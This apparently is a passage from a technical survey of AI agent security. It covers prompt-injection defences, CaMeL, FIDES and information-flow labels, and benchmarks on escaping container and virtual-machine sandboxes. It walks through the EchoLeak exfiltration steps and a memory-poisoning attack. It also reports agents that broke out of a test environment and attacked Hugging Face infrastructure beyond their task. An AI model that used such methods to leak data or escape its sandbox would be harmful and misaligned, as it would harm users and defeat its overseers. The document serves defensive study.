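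- MetaSecAlign trains the model on examples of prompt injection. The rate went from 2% to 96%.
- Four products use a separate model to detect attacks. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth, PIGuard.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they must come from injected text. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design and 95% with it, by telling the model to ignore the injected instructions if its task was only to summarise.

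On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario. The group succeeded in a scenario if any one attacker broke it.

Nasr and colleagues warn that the rates are not comparable between defences, because they kept each defence's own style of test. Their attacks on the detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger writing to a company's mail assistant would not normally see. The study still supports the premise about worst inputs, since low success rates for known attacks were almost no evidence that these defences were secure. It does not rule out training as a defence. Nasr and colleagues point out that training gave image-recognition models real protection when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, though only against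 the kinds of attack those developers generated.

### Prompt-injection results in 2026

Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an internal model that OpenAI rewards for successful attacks while it trains other models to resist them. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained on these attacks, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

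Anthropic's models have also improved. Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, where the attack is in material the agent reads while doing its job. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in a system card (a developer's published account of its tests on a model) that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on this benchmark. Claude Opus 5 did better a month later. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) gives the published figures, from 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 5.5% for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

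Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 0.2% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 3.0% of the time, so the result for Opus 5 is slightly lower than independence predicts. A likely reason is that a few attacks or scenarios account for most of the successes, while the others keep failing when repeated.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% attack success rate over 15 attempts is equivalent to about 1.5% per independent attempt, which is 30 times the 0.05% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. The tests differ in several ways, and the higher figure comes from a comparison that a competitor published. Even so, a model's score against the attacker it trained with is a poor predictor of its score against a different attacker.

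Gray Swan's own results vary widely by model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that switches models to save money could therefore lose most of its protection, unless something outside the model also enforces the policy. Even a 2.3% success rate is high for a mail assistant that handles thousands of messages from strangers.

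### A second model as a guard

Many developers add a second model as a guard, which screens what the agent reads or reviews what it is about to do. If 1% of attacks succeed against the agent's model, and the guard independently misses 1% of those, only one attack in 10,000 gets through. But models trained in similar ways are likely to share weaknesses. If the guard misses half of the attacks that succeed against the first model, one in 200 gets through, and an attacker with 200 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker can also search for a text that defeats both models, and Nasr and colleagues found that such attacks worked even against several filters together.

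A guard that screens incoming text has no information about what is normal for the company. One attack that got past a detector read like an office notice, saying a new policy required employees to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A stricter filter would catch more of these fake notices, but it would also block real ones. In the experiment with the two attack collections, an agent behind the PromptGuard detector finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one type of attack, because the detector removed documents the agent needed along with the injected text.

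Reviewing actions is easier for a guard because it can compare a proposed action with the user's request. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Anthropic's Auto Mode, which both scans incoming data and blocks dangerous actions. In a test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7% of the time without these layers and in none of 129 scenarios with them. That is an improvement, but the result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, and this bound assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test.

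A guard model meets only one of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, which is that it is always invoked. Ordinary software can ensure this. The guard is not tamper-proof in any useful sense, because an attacker can influence its decisions through the text it reads, without changing its weights. It is also far too large to verify. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such guards "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". Adding a guard may therefore lower the risk, but it does not remove the need to trust a model.

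### How much model-side measures can help

Some of the strongest evidence for improving the model's behaviour comes from OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI reported that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the system prompt and harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) of the public ChatGPT product. It also reported that, in preliminary experiments with the prompt and harness of Codex, its coding agent, the tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level under the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to test research models.

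A 100-fold reduction is valuable, and a system prompt takes little effort to write. But the report doesn't give the original rate. If it was 10%, a 100-fold cut leaves 0.1%, or ten attacks in 10,000 runs. Part of the effect may also come from the harness, the software around the model. Above all, nobody in the incident was trying to make the agents misbehave, so a test modelled on it is weak evidence of how well the system prompt holds up against inputs an attacker has designed to override it. OpenAI itself concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and recommends several independent ones.

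Model-side measures can also make attacks more expensive. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports on a search for universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model to answer more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. The research group FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, using publicly known techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost above $14,200. A cost that high would deter an attacker who wants a single document of modest value. It would do less to stop someone who can use the same attack on thousands of companies, since they pay to find it only once.

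### Policies that need judgement

Ordinary software cannot enforce every policy a company might want. A program can check whether a recipient's address is on a list, but not whether a reply is tactful or a paragraph would embarrass a client. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that terms such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in a way that formal policy languages cannot express. It proposes translating people's wishes into formal rules before the agent acts, but says that any automatic check of the translation will itself be probabilistic.

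The paper responds to this objection by dividing the work between models, which interpret and plan, and separate mechanisms, which decide which actions may go ahead. In CaMeL, for example, a model writes a plan and an interpreter enforces the policy while running it. This works well when the harmful actions are easy to describe. In the mail assistant, the model can choose the wording of a reply while the gateway requires approval for any message that might contain an internal document. The division works less well when the harm depends on what the content means. In *KAIROS*, removing the model that decided unclear cases roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The company can give such decisions to employees instead, but they also make mistakes, especially when they have to approve many messages a day.

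For policies like these, some model or person has to be in the TCB. The company can still limit what depends on their judgement. For example, it can let an assistant decide by itself whether a reply is polite, but not whether to release a contract. A misjudgement by the assistant could then embarrass the company without leaking its documents.

### Models that attack the enforcing software

The most serious objection is that capable models may also defeat the software meant to contain them. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in a service that gave them access to software packages. The reasoning about repeated attempts also applies to ordinary software, because a model can search for flaws quickly and for as long as its operator lets it run.

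*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the failed controls had not properly applied the established principles. The package service could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, so the system lacked complete mediation. This is correct, but it is a weak defence of the general position, because after any escape an analyst can find an unchecked action and call it a failure of mediation. The reply would be more convincing if designers could show in advance that a system has no such gap, which the paper admits is difficult when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

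The paper's better argument is that explicit policies differ from learned behaviour in useful ways. People can read the rules and use them to explain a decision. They can check the rules and the enforcing program against a specification, not only against known attacks. They can also tighten the rules without undoing earlier protection, because removing a permission never allows something the old rules prohibited, as long as the enforcement works correctly. Retraining a model doesn't provide that assurance. These advantages are greatest when the enforcing program is small.

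Improving the model and strengthening the software around it can also reinforce each other. Suppose a model tries to break out of its sandbox in 1% of runs, and the sandbox fails to stop 1% of those attempts. The model then escapes in one run in 10,000, and making it 100 times less likely to try reduces that to one in a million. But an attacker who finds a prompt that reliably makes the model try raises the rate to one in 100, because only the sandbox still offers protection.

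## Separating instructions from data inside an AI agent

Conventional computers keep instructions apart from data in many places. A processor can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so text from a stranger cannot run as a program. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives its whole context, including the system prompt and any email from strangers, as one sequence of tokens, and computes each new token from all of them.

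Developers use special tokens to mark where a chat model's system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and many applications wrap outside text in tags. But these markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. Training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but nothing outside the weights enforces the difference. A mail server can record which messages came from strangers, but that record doesn't restrict how the model treats the text once it is in the context.

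### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites that use a database. Programs send commands to the database in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, the visitor can type a piece of SQL, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending a command with placeholders and supplying the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as part of the command.

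In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query preserves that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, so if a job applicant hides the words "approve this CV for interview" in a CV, the model has no built-in reason to treat them differently from the recruiter's instructions. David C therefore thinks it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely, and advises against using a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable.

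The argument is convincing for the model itself but less so for the system around it. A developer can have a model write commands with gaps in them before any outside text arrives, then have ordinary software fill the gaps. Much like a parameterised query, this protects the choice of commands, but if a second model reads the outside text to fill the gaps, that text can still manipulate its output.

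### The confused deputy

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts a term from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

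The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from both the user and its own licence, and had no way to specify to the operating system which authority to use for each file. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write to it. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

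Hardy's solution was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply one for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file could not give the compiler that file as the destination for debugging output.

The mail assistant is in a similar position to the compiler. It can read internal documents and send mail on the employee's behalf, and a stranger without either permission can write text that makes it use both. However, the compiler's code always kept the user's file name separate from its own, so programmers could attach the right authority to each. A model has no such record of which words led to a decision. Capabilities would limit what the assistant can access, but if it holds one for a contract and another for sending mail, a stranger's text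 can still cause it to use them together.

One response is to reduce the model's authority according to what it reads. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing information from some party should have only that party's privileges. In the 2025 conference talk *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, Brauchler likewise says a model should be trusted only as much as its least trusted input, and recommends withdrawing tools when untrusted text arrives. After opening a stranger's email, the mail assistant could do only what the stranger could do. That is safe, but the assistant could no longer look up a document to answer the email.

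### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and chats to answer questions. It needed nothing from the employee except ordinary use of the assistant. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at the security company Aim built it:

1. The attacker sends the employee an email whose instructions appear to be meant for a human reader. It never mentions AI, so Microsoft's prompt-injection detector lets it through.
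2. The email is long and repeats the instructions under headings such as staff onboarding and leave of absence. A search on any of these topics is therefore likely to find it.
3. The employee asks Copilot a question, and the search puts the email into the context beside internal data. The instructions are to take the most sensitive information there and add it to a web address.
4. Copilot's answer contains an image at that address. Microsoft's filter removed links and images in the usual format, but missed a variant that gives the address on a separate line.
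5. The employee's browser loads images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so it passed the request, including the secret, to the attacker's server.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Aim had a working attack in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft reported that no customers were affected.

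The three defences examined the wording of the email, the format of the link and the domain of the image. None checked whether an outside email was in the context when Copilot wrote the address, or whether the address contained confidential data. Microsoft could close each gap, but an attacker would only need to find another wording, format or domain. Ravia compares the attack to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected files, which is the problem Hardy described.

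Reddy and Gujral recommend separating outside text from internal text within the prompt, for example by wrapping the outside text in tags and telling the model not to obey anything between them. This still relies on the model's learned behaviour, and Nasr and colleagues defeated a similar defence with attacks adapted to it. Reddy and Gujral also suggest controlling access by the origin of the data, which is more promising because ordinary software can enforce it.

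### The attack on ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and add them to the context of later conversations. In the SpAIware attack, a malicious page or document planted instructions in this memory that made ChatGPT leak later conversations, in much the same way as EchoLeak. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how ChatGPT's macOS app kept loading an invisible image whose address contained the user's data.

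Closing the malicious page and starting again would not stop the leak. The text had entered the memory as part of a stranger's page and was later retrieved as one of the user's own preferences. Any defence that relies on the origin of text must therefore store that origin with it. A defence that examines one conversation at a time can also miss the connection between the page and the leak. *PerMIT* describes a test, Trojan Hippo, in which a single result from an untrusted tool plants an instruction that stays dormant until a later session.

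### Instructions an agent has to follow

An agent that never followed instructions in outside text would resist prompt injection, but it would be much less useful. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a problem report on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agent finds that the report depends on another one and decides to summarise both. Agents also learn to use a tool by reading its documentation, which is a set of instructions from someone else. An employee might ask the mail assistant to do whatever a client requested in her last email. In each case the agent changes its plan because of text it has just read, as it does in a prompt injection attack. The useful cases differ from attacks in who wrote the text and how far it changes the task.

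Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes new code. Web browsers do this constantly, with several protections. A page can list which outside scripts it accepts. The browser limits which data a script can read, can isolate outside content in its own frame, and can check that a script hasn't changed since the page's developer approved it.

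These protections do not carry over to agents, because it is hard to establish where an instruction came from once it is in the context, and there is no reliable way to let a model follow one paragraph with fewer permissions than the next. A web page's owner also decides which scripts to include, whereas an agent's user often gives a vague task and expects the agent to discover the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would leave a gap, because false data can do harm without containing an instruction. For example, a wrong bank account number in an invoice can misdirect a payment.

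### Information-flow labels

Information-flow control protects an agent without relying on the model to choose which text to obey. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by source or sensitivity, tracks the labels as data moves, and enforces rules on where labelled data may go. Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) set out the underlying mathematics. Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally link information flow to Hardy's problem in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. They define when a program is free of confused-deputy attacks and relate this to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not influence trusted data.

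*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, applies Denning's model to agents. Each piece of data has a confidentiality label, public or secret, and an integrity label, trusted or untrusted. "Trusted" means the policy lets the data influence important actions. The labels have an order, written ⊑, in which public ⊑ secret and trusted ⊑ untrusted. Data may move up the order but not down, so an agent may write public data to a secret file but not secret data to a public page.

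A lattice is an ordered set in which any two labels have a join, written ⊔, the lowest label that is at or above both. (A full lattice also has a matching operation downwards, which agents do not need.) If a program computes an output from inputs a₁ to aₙ, then

label(output) = label(a₁) ⊔ label(a₂) ⊔ … ⊔ label(aₙ).

A summary of a public web page and a secret contract is secret, and a reply based on an employee's request and a stranger's email is untrusted. For a language model, everything in the context counts as an input, because nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output.

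Labels can also be lists of people. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data, and joining two such labels keeps only the people on both lists. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a text based on both. An integrity label can list who might have written the data, and joining two of these keeps everyone on either list, since any of them could have influenced the result.

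Costa and colleagues check two rules before allowing a tool call. The action rule requires that, for any call with important consequences, both the decision to make the call and its arguments carry a trusted label. The reader rule requires that, when a call sends data, every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The reader rule alone would prevent an attacker from stealing a contract, but the attacker might still make the assistant delete mail. If only the action rule applied, the assistant could release confidential data, but only when no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

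### A hostile email with labels

Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant to check today's mail about a harbour contract and send the manager a summary. The assistant opens an email from a stranger, which contains an instruction to forward the contract to the stranger's address. The assistant then fetches the contract.

| What enters the context | Its integrity | Who may read it | Label of the whole context afterwards |
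| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt and request | Trusted | Anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| Stranger's email | Untrusted | Stranger, employee | Untrusted; stranger and employee |
| Contract | Trusted | Employee, manager, company lawyer | Untrusted; employee only |

If the model follows the instructions in the stranger's email, it sends the gateway a request to email the contract to the stranger's address. The action rule blocks the request because the context is untrusted, and the reader rule blocks it because the stranger is not on the list of readers. The gateway does not need to detect the attack, and rewording the email would not change the result.

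If the model ignores the stranger and tries to send the summary to the manager, the gateway blocks that too. The summary is untrusted, and the manager is no longer on its list of readers. She was allowed to read the contract, but the stranger addressed the email only to the employee, so she may not read anything based on that email.

### Relaxing the labels

Joining labels can only make them more restrictive, so in a long conversation nearly everything becomes untrusted and almost nobody is allowed to read it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion". Researchers are looking for ways to label a model's output more precisely. One is to find a smaller set of messages that produces a similar response, regenerate the response from those alone, and give it only their labels. Others try to measure how much each input changes the output, by removing the input or examining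 the model's internal workings. These estimates are less certain, and an attacker could try to write text that has more influence than they show.

Policies can also allow deliberate exceptions. Declassification allows a particular release of confidential data, as when an employee approves sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Endorsement lets a particular piece of untrusted data count as trusted for a stated purpose, as when an employee confirms that an address found in a stranger's email is the right one. Any person or program that makes these decisions is part of the TCB. A digital signature can help with the decision, for example by proving that a tool's documentation comes from its maker, but it doesn't prove that the text is harmless.

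An exception is safer when the data can carry little information. Costa and colleagues add a value's type to its label, so that a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while rejecting free text. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. Brauchler describes a shopping assistant with a similar restriction, in which a model with few privileges reads the customer reviews and passes on only the number of the product it recommends.

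A one-bit answer can still do damage if an important decision depends on it. If the question is whether an invoice looks genuine, the attacker only needs to change the answer to "yes". Repeated answers can also leak a secret. A hundred yes-or-no answers about a secret file carry up to 100 bits, enough for a 12-character password at eight bits per character. A sound policy therefore also has to limit what depends on such answers and how many an agent may release.

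### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google and ETH Zurich, presents a design called CaMeL. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an agent's work between two models, so that the model in charge never reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains clearly how CaMeL works.

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the harbour contract to the client who requested it this morning. A "privileged" model receives only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the morning's mail, finds the address of the person who asked for the contract, fetches the contract and sends it. To find the address, the program calls a "quarantined" model, which reads the mail but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.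 It stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable without showing it to the privileged model.

The interpreter also attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's term for these records is "capabilities", although they are tags on data, not permissions like Hardy's. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their records, and allows or refuses the call.

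A hostile email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the email. Using two models is not enough, however, because the email can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the contract there. The address carries a record that it came from the email, so a policy can block the program from sending it a confidential document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a small formal language, works through a similar case. The injected text cannot change the subject or body of the reply, but the recipient's address remains marked as untrusted because it came from the email.

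A sandbox alone would not catch this attack. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that lets an agent send mail also lets it send stolen data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks the arguments of each call. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of Python, because features such as exceptions make it difficult to prove where information can flow. It argues that a language designed for security would allow stronger guarantees.

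*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent without it. But *PerMIT* reports that a later benchmark, AgentDyn, found zero utility for CaMeL in an automated test on dynamic tasks. This is probably because the privileged model has to plan before it sees any mail or documents. It can write branches for situations it foresees, but it cannot plan for an instruction it has not read.

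### FIDES

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, plans one step at a time, so it can adapt to some of what it finds. The planning model sees a tool's result only if adding it would not raise the label of the context. FIDES stores the rest in variables and shows the planner only their names. The planner can do three things with a variable:

- It can pass the variable to a tool without reading it.
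- It can put a question about the contents to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable.
- It can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to the context and raises the context's label.

To send the manager a summary of the mail, the planner fetches the messages as variables, has the quarantined model summarize them, and passes the resulting variable to the mail tool. Untrusted text affects the words of the summary but not the decision to send it or the choice of recipient. A policy can therefore allow the message by requiring a trusted label only for the decision to send and the recipient. This solves half of the problem in the harbour example, but the reader rule still keeps the summary from the manager unless someone declassifies it.

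Sometimes the next step depends on what the mail says. If the employee asks the assistant to add any requested meeting to the calendar, the planner first asks the quarantined model whether the mail contains a request, and inspects only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the details into a variable, then passes the variable to the calendar tool. This works only if the policy endorses the yes-or-no answer.

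In the AgentDojo tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. Those 21 succeeded because the planner sometimes inspected hostile text and followed it. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks provide the security, and the variables let the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block.

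| Percentage of tasks completed, without attacks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average of the four | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, but 34 points lower than that of the ordinary agent without them. On travel tasks, it did worse than the ordinary agent with checks, because the policies allowed many travel tools to run in an untrusted context anyway, and GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES's average advantage over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points, and its travel result rose from 41% to 68%.

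Some of the remaining loss in usefulness is unavoidable. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. FIDES refused most of these by design, even though the employee who wrote the request would see a failed task, because a file that a stranger might have written should not be used to authorize a payment.

The absence of successful attacks is less impressive than it seems, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if at least one attack in AgentDojo used it. Their labels were therefore certain to cover every attack in the test. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where an attack will come from. AgentDojo also recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded them after checking them by hand.

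### What the labels do not protect

Labels do not ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate. If a hostile email contains an instruction to return an empty summary and the model follows it, FIDES will still deliver that summary to the right person. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted as well as the recipient, but then the assistant could not send anything based on a stranger's email.

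By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not the answer shown to the user, which it treats as harmless. EchoLeak sent data out through an image address in such an answer. Hiding the hostile email from the planner might not have helped, because a quarantined model that read the email together with internal documents could have written the same address. Designers can extend the checks to answers or build an interface that does not load external images.

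Data can also leak through an agent's choices. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly to a place where an attacker can read it. They do not claim noninterference, the stronger property that changing the secret data would change nothing the attacker can see. For example, if the agent declines an outside meeting whenever a confidential calendar shows merger talks, the refusal reveals something about the calendar. To prevent this, a policy would have to forbid almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything secret. Message timing and network traffic size can also leak information.

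This protection also depends on correct labels. FIDES assumes that the user's messages are trusted, so an employee who copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into a request gives that paragraph full authority. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could relabel an untrusted document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it. That would let the agent complete more tasks, but it would add the detector to the TCB. EchoLeak got past a detector of this kind with a politely worded email.

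### Later systems

CaMeL checks a program while running it, so it may discover a violation only after doing most of the work. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It translates the program into a finite set of states with the possible steps between them, and marks each state with the tools called so far and the origin of their arguments. A model checker, a program that searches every possible path, then tests the result against rules in temporal logic. One such rule is

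AG(call_send_direct_msg → recipient_trusted),

where AG means "in every state on every path". The rule forbids any path on which the agent messages a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. Other rules can require one action to come before another, or require something to happen eventually, such as closing a security ticket. CaMeL's own policies cannot naturally express that last kind of rule because they look at one call at a time.

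If a path breaks a rule, the model checker returns that path, and CaMeLoT uses it to prompt the privileged model for a corrected program. Because the check simplifies loops, it can reject some safe programs. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, can't be checked until the program runs. CaMeLoT can also use a language model to turn a request in ordinary English into formal rules. If a company relies on that translation for security, the model that produces it is in the TCB, since a rule it leaves out will never be checked.

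*PerMIT* applies the separation to long-term memory, where the ChatGPT attack took place. The agent gets a reference to each untrusted memory but cannot read its content. Before the agent can use that content in a sensitive tool, a person or a verifier model must confirm the exact value for that tool. The agent can otherwise plan freely. No attack succeeded in the Trojan Hippo tests that the paper reports, and PerMIT's central guarantees have machine-checked proofs.

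In *PerMIT*, a confirmation covers each value in a call separately and remains valid for later calls to the same tool. If an employee confirmed the text of a contract for a message to the company's lawyer, and separately confirmed a client's address for a newsletter, the agent could later send the contract to the client without asking again. The company's rule requires approval of the specific message and address together, so the mail assistant would need a stricter check.

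## What a sandbox around an agent relies on

Labels and approvals at the gateway protect the mail assistant only if its agent has no way to act except through the gateway. The TCB for the company's secrecy rule left out the agent software on that condition. A sandbox can enforce the condition, but then the TCB includes everything the sandbox relies on. Using a sandbox is worthwhile if it is smaller and easier to examine than the agent inside it.

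### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Programs request access to files, devices and the network from the operating system's kernel. In a process sandbox, the kernel denies some of these requests from one program and anything it starts, but the program otherwise runs in the user's normal environment. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a process sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that by default, commands can write to the project folder but cannot use the network. They can also read most of the disk, because compilers and similar tools need files from all over it. Keys stored outside the project may therefore be readable, and only the network block stops commands from sending them elsewhere.

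A container gives a program its own view of files, processes and the network, but the program still uses the host machine's kernel. The container runtime, such as Docker's, sets up this view. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor divides the real hardware between it and the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with very few virtual devices, which makes it faster to start and leaves less to attack.

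| Type | What must work to keep the agent inside | Effect of a flaw in the kernel the agent uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel, the rules, and the program that applies them to each command | The agent may take over the host |
| Container | The host's kernel, the container runtime, and the settings of both | The agent may take over the host |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor, the processor, and the host software behind virtual disks, network cards and shared folders | The agent may take over the virtual machine, but needs another weakness to reach the host |

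None of the three controls where data may go. An agent that calls a hosted model or reads web pages needs a network connection, so its operator has to add a filter that limits the connection to approved destinations. For secrecy, the TCB includes the filter and any approved destination that could pass the data on.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the largest model providers typically use microVMs or similar isolation, while many open-source agents and developers' tools use ordinary Docker containers. The paper cites guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a container alone is generally not a strong security boundary. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary permissions.

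### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure how well models can break out of containers. It has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers deliberately introduced. The weakness is in the software that manages groups of containers in four scenarios, in the container runtime or its settings in eight, and in the kernel in six. The model gets a command line inside the container and an instruction to read a file outside it, but no information about the weakness. The container runs inside a virtual machine, which still confines a model that escapes the container.

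In the first tests, each model had five attempts at each scenario. The best models usually succeeded at the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, which have scenarios that would take a specialist less than half an hour. These scenarios include common configuration mistakes, such as giving a container access to Docker's controls. At the third level, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at the fourth or fifth. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that models had not solved the kernel-level exploits.

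That result held for about two months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, escaped at least once in all 18 scenarios. Marchand and colleagues compare this with Opus 4.5's 56% success rate, but that rate is a share of all attempts, while the Mythos Preview figure counts scenarios solved at least once in five tries. Mythos Preview still failed 14 attempts. It also had a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the original budget. The original paper had warned that failure at one budget does not rule out success at a larger one, since success rates rose steadily with the number of tokens.

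All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts ended with the sandbox crashing, usually because of the model's own exploit. The benchmark had no monitoring, but a company would probably notice such a crash in its own system. Every scenario contains a weakness, so the benchmark provides little evidence about containers with current patches and careful settings. It does show that a company can no longer assume that a known kernel flaw is too difficult for a model to exploit.

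During the benchmark's development, models escaped in four ways the researchers hadn't intended. Two of these used default login details for the surrounding virtual machine, so the container's defences made no difference.

An agent can also escape from a virtual machine. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* reported in July 2026 that researchers at Accomplish AI had used a Linux kernel flaw to get Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent out of a virtual machine on a Mac. Control of the virtual machine's kernel should not by itself give access to the host, so the escape probably also depended on something the host shared with the virtual machine. Accomplish AI's advice to restrict the agent's access to folders also suggests this.

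### Complete mediation and the semantic gap

Even an unbreakable sandbox has to let some actions out, or the agent would be useless. Those actions cross what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the action boundary, which consists of all the interfaces through which an agent can read or affect protected resources, including files, commands, the network and stored memory. Complete mediation requires a check at every interface. Several programs, such as a network filter and a tool gateway, can share the work if together they cover every interface.

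A monitor can cover every route most easily at a low level, where everything the agent does becomes a file operation or a network request. But at that level the monitor has little information about what an action means. When the mail assistant sends a contract, the kernel handles a request to write bytes to a connection, and those bytes are probably encrypted. A rule about system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel) therefore can't express "do not send this document". This mismatch between the terms of a policy and the events a monitor can observe is called the semantic gap.

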